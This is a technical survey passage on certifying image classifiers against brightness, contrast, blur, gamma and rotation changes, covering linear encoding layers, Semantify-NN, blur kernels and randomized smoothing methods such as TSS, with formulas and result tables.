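Adding an offset k to every pixel of an image x gives x + k. This has the same form as a neural network layer, which multiplies its input by weights and adds a bias. Here the input is k, all the weights are 1 and the bias is the image. If we put this layer in front of the classifier, the combined network takes k as its only input and outputs the class scores for the image with that offset. Certifying the image then means checking this network over a range of k, which standard verifiers can do. Each image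 needs its own first layer, because the image is the layer's bias.

Take again the network that outputs pixel 1 minus pixel 2, with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.4 and a shared offset of up to 0.1 either way. Pixel-wise intervals allow an error of 0.2 either way. With the extra layer, the calculation is

pixels = (1, 1) × k + (0.5, 0.4)

output = (1 − 1) × k + (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1.

The weights on k cancel and the error is zero. If this output were the correct class's lead over another class, the intervals would give a lower limit of −0.1 and certification would fail, even though no brightness shift changes the lead.

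Contrast adds a second input, c. Multiplying every pixel by 1 + c and then adding b gives (1 + c)x + b, which is linear in c and b because x is fixed. In the example, the output becomes 0.1 × (1 + c), which lies between 0.08 and 0.12 for contrast changes of up to 20%. Pixel-wise intervals only bound it between −0.28 and 0.48.

The extra layer does little for a verifier that passes only intervals from one layer to the next, because the extra layer would turn k straight back into separate limits for each pixel. It is useful with linear bounds and with splitting.

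*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) was an early use of this encoding. It passes the combined network to a mixed-integer solver, which makes the method complete. On an MNIST network with 1,481 units, the solver decided robustness for all 100 test images, in about a second each, for contrast changes of up to 1% and brightness offsets between 0.01 and 0.03. Only 2 images were robust. The paper's encoding also includes a layer that approximates interpolation by letting every pixel vary separately, so some of the 98 failures may be due mostly to that layer rather than to the changes in brightness and contrast.

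### Semantify-NN: transformations made of straight pieces

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which provides such layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. The colour and lighting changes are piecewise linear, so ReLU units can reproduce them exactly.

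Clipping is the simplest case. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so software cuts off anything outside that range. For an unclipped value t, the clipped value is

ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1).

A pixel of 0.95 with an offset of 0.1 gives 1.05 − 0.05 = 1, the correct clipped value. Clipping adds a kink for every pixel that can reach a limit, and the verifier has to enclose those kinks. A handwritten digit on a pure black background has many such pixels, because any negative offset clips the background. But these background kinks all lie at an offset of zero, so splitting the brightness range at zero removes them.

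Hue is a position on the colour wheel. Over one trip around the wheel, the red value of a colour stays at its maximum, falls in a straight line to its minimum, stays there and then rises again. This graph has four bends, and four ReLU units, one for each bend, can reproduce it.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured how large a change they could certify on average. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units. Hue is converted to degrees, while saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

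| Method | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for all pixels | 0.2° | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| A separate limit for each pixel | 1.7° | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Extra layer | 21° | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| Extra layer, with the range split | 58° | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Smallest harmful change found by grid search | 87° | 0.342 | 0.263 |

The extra layer alone extends the certified lightness range 47 times compared with separate pixel limits, and splitting extends it another five times. The resulting range comes close to the changes that fool the network, so a better verifier could add little for lightness. These averages are somewhat generous, though, because Mohapatra and colleagues considered only one randomly chosen wrong class for each of the 200 test images. Ruling out all the wrong classes could shrink the ranges.

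Results for rotation were much worse. A pixel of the original image affects a given pixel of the rotated image only over a narrow range of angles, where its weight rises from zero and falls back. Straight lines fit this rise and fall poorly. Without splitting, the certified rotation averaged 0.63 degrees on a two-layer MNIST network and 0.008 degrees on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus attribute the looseness to bounding each operation separately, which DeepG avoids.

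Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that ordinary splitting would take about 40,000 pieces. They instead computed each unit's range on many small pieces, merged those ranges and used one shared set of linear bounds for all the pieces. With 100 pieces in every half degree, the average certified rotation rose to 46.2 degrees on MNIST and 10.7 on CIFAR-10. Grid search found the first failures at an average of 51.4 degrees on MNIST and 30.8 on CIFAR-10, so about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 range up to the first known failure remained uncertified.

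They also proved a theorem that explains why some transformations need so much splitting. If a verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, with one set of linear bounds, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. In their example, the average of two pictures of a handwritten 3 looks like an 8. No single pass can certify a good classifier on both pictures, because it would also have to prove that the classifier labels the 8 as a 3.

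For unclipped brightness and contrast, the theorem does not require the verifier to prove anything extra, because the average of two brightened versions of an image is itself a brightened version.

### Blur as a fade between two images

A fade from one fixed image to another has the same property. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) modelled haze as such a fade, with (1 − ε) times the image plus ε times a fog colour. They verified networks against haze but only tested them against blur. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) extended verification to camera shake, box blur and sharpening.

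Blurring software replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, an operation called convolution. The weights form a small grid called the kernel. A kernel with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere leaves the image unchanged. A 3-by-3 box blur has 1/9 everywhere. A kernel for camera shake along a diagonal has 1/3 in the three entries on that diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The sharpening kernel has 2 in the centre and −1/4 at the four nearest neighbours.

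Brückner and Lomuscio introduce a strength z that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full kernel), and let every entry change along a straight line in between. For diagonal camera shake, the centre is 1 − 2z/3 and the other two entries on the diagonal are z/3. The entries always add up to 1, which preserves the overall brightness. Since convolution only multiplies and adds, the blurred image is also linear in z:

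blurred image = (1 − z) × x + z × y,

where y is the fully blurred image. The first layer therefore has x as its bias and y − x as its weights, and ordinary image-processing code can compute both.

Robustness to blur needs a proof because blur strength is continuous. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that if only the kernel size changed, in whole pixels, there would be finitely many blurred images, and one could run the network on each.

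Brückner and Lomuscio used the verifier VENUS and split the range of z. Their largest network was ResNet18, with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They picked 50 images that it classified correctly. The table shows the share of these images they certified, and gives the direction of the camera shake in degrees.

| Kernel and strength | Box blur | Sharpening | Shake, 0° | Shake, 45° | Shake, 90° | Shake, 135° |
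|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, up to 0.2 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 3 by 3, up to 1 | 64% | 92% | 84% | 80% | 84% | 70% |
| 9 by 9, up to 0.2 | 92% | 92% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| 9 by 9, up to 1 | 20% | 80% | 38% | 34% | 34% | 42% |

For every image, VENUS either certified the image or found a strength at which the network gives the wrong answer. The low figures in the last row are therefore due to the network's mistakes rather than loose bounds. Some of those mistakes are understandable, since a 9-by-9 kernel spans more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

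The reported times appear to be totals for each set of images. If so, verification took 75 to 300 seconds per image for ResNet18 and about 2 seconds for three small MNIST networks with two to six layers. Brückner and Lomuscio also tested four other CIFAR-10 networks from past verification contests. Across all of these networks, kernel size and strength affected the share of images certified much more than network size did.

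On the MNIST networks, the share of images certified depended strongly on the direction of the shake. With the 9-by-9 kernel at strengths up to 1, VENUS certified 80% of 45 images for shake at 90 degrees but only 29% at 135 degrees.

An earlier method, which does not use the single parameter, gives much looser bounds. *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, 2022) bounds each blurred pixel by the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood. This covers every possible blur of a given size, but near an edge between black and white it allows each pixel to take any value, independently of the others. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and could not certify a single image with it on any of their networks, even with a 3 by 3 kernel. The verifier nearly always found a counterexample, but it could choose each pixel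 separately, so the counterexample need not be an image that any one blur kernel produces.

### Blurs that the straight line misses

The strength z is convenient for a verifier but does not correspond to how a moving camera blurs an image. *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a motion-blur kernel as the share of the exposure time spent at each displacement. By this description, a nine-pixel shake at z = 0.5 comes from a camera that holds still for half the exposure and sweeps across all nine pixels in the other half, which produces a sharp image with a faint streak. A steadily moving camera with a shorter exposure would smear the image evenly over a shorter path, for example with weights of 0.2 on five pixels, and no value of z in the nine-pixel family produces that kernel.

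For steady motion along a row of pixels, a series of linear fades between blur kernels could close this gap. If each pixel's weight is the share of the path that crosses it, a centred path four pixels long has the weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. This is exactly 37.5% of the three-pixel kernel plus 62.5% of the five-pixel kernel. Fading from one pixel to three, then from three to five and so on, covers every path length, and each step needs only a layer of the same kind. Brückner and Lomuscio start every fade from the sharp image, so their certificates cover all path lengths only up to three pixels.

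The angle is harder to handle because each certificate holds for one direction, and fading between two directions produces a cross-shaped smear instead of a streak at an angle in between. Brückner and Lomuscio certified four directions and four kernel sizes. For comparison, *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023) calculates that a classifier would need 13,034 classes to tell apart the blurs from 99 lengths and 180 angles. A rolling camera smears the edges of the picture more than the centre, so no single kernel describes the result.

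Blur weights are positive and add up to 1, so a blurred pixel stays between 0 and 1. Sharpening can push a white pixel with black neighbours up to 2, and the layer that Brückner and Lomuscio describe doesn't clip values back to that range. Their sharpening certificates therefore cover the unclipped values, which differ from the image that ordinary software would save. Adding the two ReLU units from Semantify-NN would fix this.

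The other problem is that the camera clips bright light, which no extra layer can fix. Suppose a lamp is ten times as bright as the sensor can record, so its pixel is clipped to 1. If camera motion spreads the lamp's light evenly over nine pixels, each receives about 1.1, and the photograph shows a solid white streak. Blurring the recorded pixel gives 1/9, a dark grey. The certificate covers the grey smear but not the white streak, because the recorded image no longer contains the lamp's true brightness. Zeng and colleagues likewise exclude saturated sensors from their model.

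In one industrial case, the blur's width is itself a parameter. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, studied an airborne infrared wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again list as the contest's winner in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Refaeli's team first checked that the detector's confidence never falls below its starting value as a fire's signal grows to twice its original strength. The signal is linear in its strength, so one extra layer with one input was enough to represent the change. The verifier settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes, proving the property for 56% and finding a counterexample for the other 44%. A counterexample is not necessarily a missed fire, because the detector's confidence can drop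 slightly and still be above the alarm threshold.

Refaeli and colleagues then asked whether the detector still raises the alarm for every position of the fire within a pixel, every plausible blur width and every intensity in the operating range. The sensor manufacturer's blur formula is not linear in position or width, so they trained a small network with four inputs to approximate it and put that network in front of the detector. This time the verifier proved 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and reached the four-hour limit on 1,251. The proofs took more than two hours on average on a graphics processor, and they hold only for images produced by the small network. That network's errors were below the sensor's noise level on validation data, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified it over the full range of inputs.

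## Random brightness and blur: certificates for ImageNet classifiers

Verifying one small CIFAR-10 photograph against blur took minutes with ResNet18, and the networks that classify full-size ImageNet photographs are much harder to verify. Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size, but when it adds noise to every pixel, it certifies brightness shifts of only about 0.008 on ImageNet. Transformation-Specific Smoothing (TSS), by Li and colleagues, avoids this limit by adding noise to the transformation's parameter instead. It takes the classifier's most common prediction over randomly brightened or blurred copies of the image.

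### Why a vote over random offsets gives a proof

For brightness, the vote draws random offsets e from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It classifies x + e for each one and outputs the most common class. Suppose class A gets a share p of the votes, and someone then brightens the image by b before the system receives it. The vote now classifies

(x + b) + e = x + (b + e).

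These are still brightened copies of x. Only the distribution of the total offset has changed, because its centre has moved from 0 to b. The proof for pixel noise therefore applies again, with one number in place of 150,528 pixel values. The least favourable classifier answers A for every total offset up to some threshold and gives another answer beyond it. If its share for A is p, the threshold is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), and A loses its majority when the centre reaches that point. The vote cannot change as long as

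|b| < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this gives an offset of 0.3 × 1.28 ≈ 0.38. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels. On a 224-by-224 image, an offset of 0.38 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 149, far more than smoothing with pixel noise can certify.

The argument works because brightness is a resolvable transformation, meaning that two applications in a row equal one application with a combined parameter:

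T(T(x, k), j) = T(x, m), where m depends on k and j but not on x.

For brightness, m is k + j. Without this property, the vote on the changed image would include images that could not have appeared in the original vote, and we could infer nothing about them from p. Rotation lacks the property because of interpolation, so TSS handles rotation and scaling by a different method. The camera shake that Brückner and Lomuscio verified also lacks it, because smearing an image evenly over three pixels twice gives the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which is not an even smear of any length.

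### Gaussian blur and exponential noise

Gaussian blur uses a kernel shaped like a bell curve. A blur with variance v followed by one with variance w equals a single blur with variance v + w, exactly for ideal kernels and approximately for the truncated ones that software uses. The variance cannot be negative, because no Gaussian blur undoes another. Normal noise can be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the variance from an exponential distribution, which produces only positive numbers.

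With rate r, this exponential distribution has mean 1/r, and a variance drawn from it exceeds a with probability e^(−ra). The distribution is also memoryless, meaning that among draws that exceed a, the excess over a has the same distribution as the original draws. If an image already has extra blur of variance a, the system's vote on it has the same distribution as the vote on the clean image when only copies with blur variance above a are counted.

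In the worst case, all the wrong answers in the clean vote, a share of 1 − p, come from those heavily blurred copies. They then make up a share of (1 − p) / e^(−ra) of the new vote. This stays below one half if

a < ln(1 / (2(1 − p))) / r.

At p = 0.9, the limit is ln(5)/r, or about 1.61/r. Li and colleagues use a mean of 10 for ImageNet, so r is 0.1. The certificate then covers an extra variance of up to 16, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about four pixels.

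They also compared several noise distributions. The table gives the certified shift from their formulas when each distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The folded normal is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable. Like the exponential, it certifies only positive shifts.

| Noise | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
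| Laplace | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Folded normal | 1.61 | 3.15 | 4.34 |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |

Exponential noise has its largest advantage when the vote is nearly unanimous. This comparison assumes the classifier reaches the same p under every kind of noise, which may not be true. Li and colleagues therefore trained and certified classifiers against Gaussian blur using exponential, uniform and folded normal noise. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified range on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

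### What TSS certified

Li and colleagues trained each classifier on randomly transformed images and also penalized it for giving different answers on different copies of the same image. They certified 500 test images per dataset, using 100,000 random copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001. The table shows certified accuracy, with the covered range in brackets. Brightness offsets refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the voting classifier's accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs.

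| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±0.5) | 87.0% (±0.4) | 70.0% (±0.4) | 72.2% |
| Contrast and brightness | 97.6% (±50%, ±0.5) | 82.4% (±40%, ±0.4) | 61.4% (±40%, ±0.4) | 72.2% |
| Translation | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) | 73.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.6% (variance 36) | 63.6% (variance 16) | 51.6% (variance 36) | 59.2% |

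On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 63.6% when only contrast changed, by up to 40%. An ordinary classifier correctly classified 74.4% of the unchanged photographs. Its accuracy fell to 8.2% when Li and colleagues searched for harmful blurs within the same range, and to 0% when they searched for harmful changes to contrast and brightness together.

For brightness, the voting classifier loses only about two percentage points of accuracy on unchanged photographs and keeps a certificate for nearly all those it gets right. For blur, it loses 15 points before any attack. A variance of 36 is a blur with a standard deviation of six pixels, and the classifier has to recognize many copies that are even blurrier.

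The translation result applies to images shifted by whole pixels, with the empty margin filled by a mirror image of the picture. Filling the margin with black would break resolvability, because the part of the picture that leaves the frame would not return when the image moves back. A camera that turns slightly would instead capture new scenery in the margin. Translation also permits a simpler method, which is to run the classifier on every whole-pixel shift, since there are finitely many. When Li and colleagues did this with their trained classifiers, without the vote, 43.2% of ImageNet images passed for shifts of up to 100 pixels. TSS certified 50.0%, so the vote was more robust than the plain classifier.

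The amount of noise limits the range that can be certified. With 100,000 noisy copies and normal noise of standard deviation σ, even a unanimous vote certifies a shift of only about 3.8σ. For translation with σ = 20 pixels, a range of 100 pixels would require 5σ, so certified accuracy was 0%. It was 50.0% with σ = 30 and 55.4% with σ = 40.

With exponential noise of mean 5, certified accuracy for blur was also 0%. Only about 75 of the 100,000 copies would have a variance above 36, so fewer than 38 wrong answers in the whole vote could rule out a certificate. At a mean of 10, about 2,700 copies exceed 36, and a certificate is still possible with over a thousand wrong answers. A mean of 20 allows more errors, but it reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs from 59.2% to 53.2% and certified accuracy to 48.4%.

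Li and colleagues also tested the classifiers they had trained for blur, brightness, contrast and translation together on corruptions that no certificate covered, using standard sets of images with artificial fog, snow, frost and other damage. At the highest severity, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary classifier and 65.6% for one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered versions of each image. On ImageNet, accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary classifier and 25.7% for AugMix. Training for the certified transformations therefore helped somewhat with these corruptions, but less than AugMix did on ImageNet.

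### Gamma correction and the effect of rounding

The brightness certificates assume that pixel values can go above 1 or below 0. Cameras and image files clip values to that range, which breaks resolvability. For example, a pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as two further parameters of the transformation, but they leave clipping out of their experiments.

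Gamma correction, a common transformation, raises each pixel value to a power γ, which brightens the image if γ is below 1 and darkens it if γ is above 1. Pixel values between 0 and 1 stay in that range. Applying γ and then β gives (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ), so gamma correction is also resolvable, but its parameters multiply instead of adding.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw γ from a Rayleigh distribution, which has only positive values and is lopsided. They scale it so that half the draws fall below 1, the value that leaves the image unchanged. The probability of a draw below z is then 1 − 2^(−z²). For darkening, the least favourable classifier is right for all powers up to a threshold and wrong beyond it. Class A keeps its majority until the median of the combined power reaches the threshold.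 The same reasoning in the other direction covers brightening, and the certified range is

√(log₂(1/p)) < γ < √(log₂(1/(1 − p))).

At p = 0.9, this runs from 0.39 to 1.82, which takes a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to anything between 0.76 and 0.28.

One could also take the logarithm of γ, which turns multiplication into addition, and use normal noise. On CIFAR-10, Rayleigh noise gave better certificates than normal, Laplace or uniform noise on the logarithm for small powers, but not for large ones. The choice of noise therefore depends on whether brightening or darkening matters more.

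With 1,000 copies per image, Muravev and Petiushko certified 63% of ImageNet photographs for powers γ from 0.1 to 2.68, and 81% of CIFAR-10 images for powers from 0.154 to 2.44. These figures assume that the corrected pixel values aren't rounded, but an ordinary image file has only 256 levels per colour. At γ = 0.1, pixels of 0.5 and 0.6 are only four or five levels apart after correction, so a second correction can't restore the original values accurately.

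To cover rounding, Muravev and Petiushko use an inner and an outer vote. The inner vote adds noise to the pixels so that small rounding errors cannot change its result. The outer vote varies the power γ and uses the inner vote as its classifier. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 13% for γ from 0.71 to 1.33, and to 18% for γ from 0.86 to 1.15. Raising the allowed failure probability of the votes from 0.001 to 0.01 increased accuracy for the wider range to 20%. For the narrower range, the same change combined with an increase from 20 to 40 outer copies raised accuracy to 33%.

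Rounding only partly explains this drop. Each outer vote requires many inner ones, so Muravev and Petiushko used only 40 outer copies for the wider range. They also subtract about 11 percentage points from p, mostly because their limit on the rounding error holds for only 90% of cases. By their formulas, a single wrong answer among the 40 copies then rules out the certificate. More computation would probably help, but ImageNet would still be harder than CIFAR-10 because the l2 size of the rounding error grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is about seven times as large on ImageNet.

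### Combining transformations

A real change in lighting may alter both brightness and contrast, and a camera may move and lose focus at the same moment. If all the parameters simply add and have independent normal noise, the condition in TSS is

√((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)² + …) < Φ⁻¹(p).

The winning class needs 84.1% of the vote to certify a shift of one standard deviation in one parameter, 92.1% to certify such shifts in two parameters together, and 97.7% in four. The extra noise also makes every copy harder to recognize, so the winning class's share, p, tends to fall as the required share rises.

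Changing the contrast also rescales the brightness noise. If contrast rises by 40%, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 acts on the original image like noise of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Li and colleagues first compute how far p could drop under the narrower noise and then apply the condition above. The required share is about 96.3% for a 40% rise in contrast with an offset of 0.4, compared with 84.1% for the offset alone.

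Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replace such separate derivations with one numerical procedure for any combination of resolvable transformations. They treat the correct class's share of the vote as a function of the transformation parameters and calculate how steeply it could fall at each point for any classifier with the same share. Adding up these slopes along a path that starts from no change shows how far the parameters can move before the share might drop to one half. For brightness with normal noise, the sum can be done exactly and gives σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the same range as TSS.

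For harder combinations, they estimate the slopes from random samples on a grid of parameter values. The stated failure probability of 0.001 covers only the vote count, not the error in these estimates. In their tests on contrast with brightness, larger samples barely changed the results, which is reassuring but does not bound the error. Their certificates are therefore somewhat weaker than those from TSS, whose formulas are exact.

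Korzh and colleagues tested certification on 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50, a standard network, and 1,000 copies per photograph. For single transformations, certified accuracy was 69% for brightness offsets up to 0.4, 68% for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, and 49% for translations up to 56 pixels along each axis.

| Combination | Ranges | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, brightness | 0.6 to 1.4; ±0.4 | 62% |
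| Gamma, contrast | 0.8 to 1.4; 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% |
| Brightness, translation | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% |
| Contrast, translation | 0.8 to 1.2; ±25 pixels | 9% |
| Contrast, brightness, translation | 0.8 to 1.2; ±0.2; ±15 pixels | 6% |
| Contrast, brightness, translation, blur | 0.95 to 1.05; ±0.1; ±3 pixels; blur parameter 1 to 3 | 20% |

The four-way combination does better than the three-way one only because its ranges are much narrower. A contrast change of 5% is hard to notice. When Korzh and colleagues combined translation with a wide range of contrast, the correct class often got less than half the votes, which rules out a certificate.

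Smoothing can achieve higher figures than these. For the same four transformations on ImageNet, TSS reached 32.8%, with contrast changes of up to 20%, brightness offsets up to 0.2, translations up to 10 pixels and blur variances up to 10. The ranges for contrast, brightness and translation are all wider than those in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues used different training and 100 times as many copies, and either could account for much of the difference.

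### The cost of the vote

Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies and needed 45 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet photograph for brightness, and 326 seconds for contrast and brightness together. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 copies and took about 2.7 seconds per photograph for contrast and brightness together, after 170 seconds of preparation. But using fewer copies shortens the range that can be certified. For brightness, a unanimous vote certifies at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, compared with 3.8σ with 100,000.

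As with pixel noise, the system must also run the vote on every image it receives, which is a serious burden for a vehicle that must react to each camera frame. The certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. In practice, the system uses a limited number of copies, so the vote can occasionally give a different answer, or abstain when the result is too close.

The vote may add little robustness for its extra computation. Muravev and Petiushko changed γ in small steps and recorded the value at which each classifier first made a mistake. The voting classifier was hardly more robust than the same network without the vote, because training on gamma-corrected images had already provided most of the robustness. For gamma correction, the main benefit of the extra computation is therefore the proof. The plain network is much faster and may be nearly as reliable, but the certificate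 does not apply to it.

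## Random rotation: certificates when transformations do not compose

Smoothing over brightness works because two offsets in a row equal one combined offset. But rotating a pixel image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30, so the proof for brightness does not apply to rotation.

### Why two rotations differ from one

In a black image with pixels one unit apart, a single white pixel of value 1 sits at (1, 0), just to the right of the centre. After a clockwise rotation by φ, the pixel at (1, 0) takes its value from the source position (cos φ, sin φ), where bilinear interpolation gives the white pixel a weight of cos φ × (1 − sin φ). Rotating by 30 degrees therefore gives a value of 0.43. The weight is 0.81 for 10 degrees and 0.62 for 20 degrees, and the other pixels used in the second step are black, so rotating by 10 degrees and then by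 20 gives 0.81 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50. Rotating by 30 degrees and then back by 30 leaves the pixel at 0.37 instead of 1.

The frame causes a second difference. Suppose a detail lies just below the top edge, 15 degrees left of vertical as seen from the centre. A single clockwise turn of 30 degrees moves it to the matching place on the right, still in the picture. If the image is turned by only 10 degrees first, the detail moves above the frame and is lost, so a further turn of 20 degrees cannot bring it back.

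A vote over random rotations of an already rotated image uses twice-rotated images, which never appeared in the vote on the original.

### Absorbing the difference with pixel noise

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) treats the difference between an image rotated by γ and then by β, and the same image rotated once by β + γ, as a small pixel perturbation. Let E be an upper bound on the l2 distance between these two images. If the classifier whose answers are voted on gives the same answer for both, the double rotation can be treated as a single rotation and the proof for brightness applies.

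An ordinary network has no guaranteed stability of this kind, so Fischer and colleagues put a second vote inside the first, over copies with Gaussian pixel noise. Muravev and Petiushko later used the same design for rounding errors. The two conditions are

E < σ_pixel × Φ⁻¹(inner vote share)

|γ| < σ_angle × Φ⁻¹(outer vote share − ρ),

where ρ is a small allowance for random angles at which the error exceeds E. With E = 1.35 and pixel noise of 0.55, a setting they used for large photographs, the inner vote must be at least 99.3% unanimous.

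The method therefore needs a small E, and two preparation steps keep it small. A circular mask blacks out the roughly 21% of a square picture that lies outside the largest centred circle, which removes the problem of corners lost in rotation. A Gaussian blur then removes fine detail, where interpolation errors are largest. On ImageNet, the largest error Fischer and colleagues observed was 0.91 with both steps, 9.25 without the blur and 70.66 without the mask.

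### Heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees

Fischer and colleagues offer three guarantees, which differ in how they obtain E.

The heuristic version ignores the error and runs only the outer vote, but it works well as a defence. When an attacker picked the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 26% of images correctly and the vote 85%. However, the radius formula no longer guarantees that the prediction is stable. Fischer and colleagues computed the radius for 30 images from each dataset and then tried rotations inside it. The prediction changed for 14 of the CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no MNIST images. With the circular mask, the CIFAR-10 count was 10. That count fell to zero when they rotated the original image once by the combined angle, which confirms that the double rotation caused the changes.

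The distributional version estimates E from sample images. In its stricter form, the same value of E is used for all images, and a statistical test shows what share of images from the same source that value covers. The table gives certified accuracy for this form. The 0° column gives the vote's accuracy on unrotated images, and Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

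| Images | E | 0° | Up to 10° | Up to 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 32% | 30% | 25% | 351 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 64% | 62% | 50% | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 16% | 12% | 6% | 100 |

In all four rows, E covers at least 99% of images. Lowering E to 0.95 doubles the 30-degree figure for ImageNet to 12%, but covers only 75% of images. Coverage also depends on the interpolation method. On ImageNet, an E of 1.20 covers 97% of images with bilinear interpolation but 28% with bicubic, a common alternative.

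These are corrected figures. Fischer and colleagues originally reported 73% for Restricted ImageNet at NeurIPS, and the figure fell to 50% after they fixed a bug in their implementation. Even the corrected ImageNet results do not prove worst-case robustness. For the smaller images, interval arithmetic bounds the error over every angle an attacker might choose. This was too slow for large photographs, so Fischer and colleagues took the largest error among ten random angles, and they say the certificate then holds only against random attacks.

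A looser form of the distributional guarantee computes a separate E for each test image. This raises certified accuracy for 30-degree rotations to 90% on MNIST and 16% on ImageNet, again with sampled errors for ImageNet. Computing E this way requires the unrotated image, so a system cannot use this guarantee to check a picture whose rotation is unknown.

The individual guarantee provides that check by showing that the original image would have received the same label as the rotated one. The system has only the rotated image and a range that contains the angle. Since E depends on the original, Fischer and colleagues first work out which originals could have produced the rotated image.

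Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9, and that for every angle in the range at least 37% of its weight came from one particular original pixel. The other pixels contributed at most 0.63, so the original pixel was at least (0.9 − 0.63)/0.37 ≈ 0.73. Each received pixel limits several original pixels in this way, and combining the limits gives a range for every original pixel. Repeating the calculation with these ranges in place of the full range from 0 to 1 narrows them further. The method also splits the range of angles into pieces and rules out any piece where the limits contradict one another. The remaining ranges give an upper limit on the interpolation error for every original that could have produced the received image.

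On MNIST, with attacks of up to 10 degrees, the vote classified 82% of the attacked images correctly, and for 81% the method certified that the original would get the same label. The method took about 25 seconds per image. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. The method fails on ImageNet because the ranges of possible values for some original pixels remain very wide. The error limit is around 40, but a usable value is at most 2.

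The stricter distributional form can also check received images, if one accepts that its E may be too small for about one image in a hundred. For 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, the label was correct and this form certified that the rotation had not changed it.

### TSS: many sampled angles and pixel noise

For rotation and scaling, TSS avoids double rotation altogether. Its vote uses only pixel noise, and the random copies are not rotated. To certify an image for a range of angles, Li and colleagues rotate it by many evenly spaced angles and compute an ordinary pixel-noise certificate around each result. Each certificate covers a ball of images. If the balls together contain the image at every angle in the range, the vote cannot change. This requires

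M < R,

where R is the smallest certified radius among the sampled images and M is an upper limit on the l2 distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one.

Balls of pixel changes fit rotation badly when one ball has to cover the whole range, but here each covers only a sliver of it. The hard part is to prove M. Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring samples and calculate the squared distance d to a sampled image at each. Between two adjacent fine angles u and v,

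d(φ) ≤ (d(u) + d(v))/2 + L × (v − u),

where L is a limit on how fast d can change with the angle. They calculate L from the picture by adding up a contribution from each pixel, which grows with its distance from the centre and with the contrast among the pixels it passes over.

The fine angles take little compute because they require rotating and subtracting images but not running the network. Only the coarse angles need a vote. Li and colleagues measured the effect of both on CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction combined with brightness changes of up to 0.1. The last two columns show certified accuracy at two levels of pixel noise.

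| Coarse angles | Fine angles per gap | Average M | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
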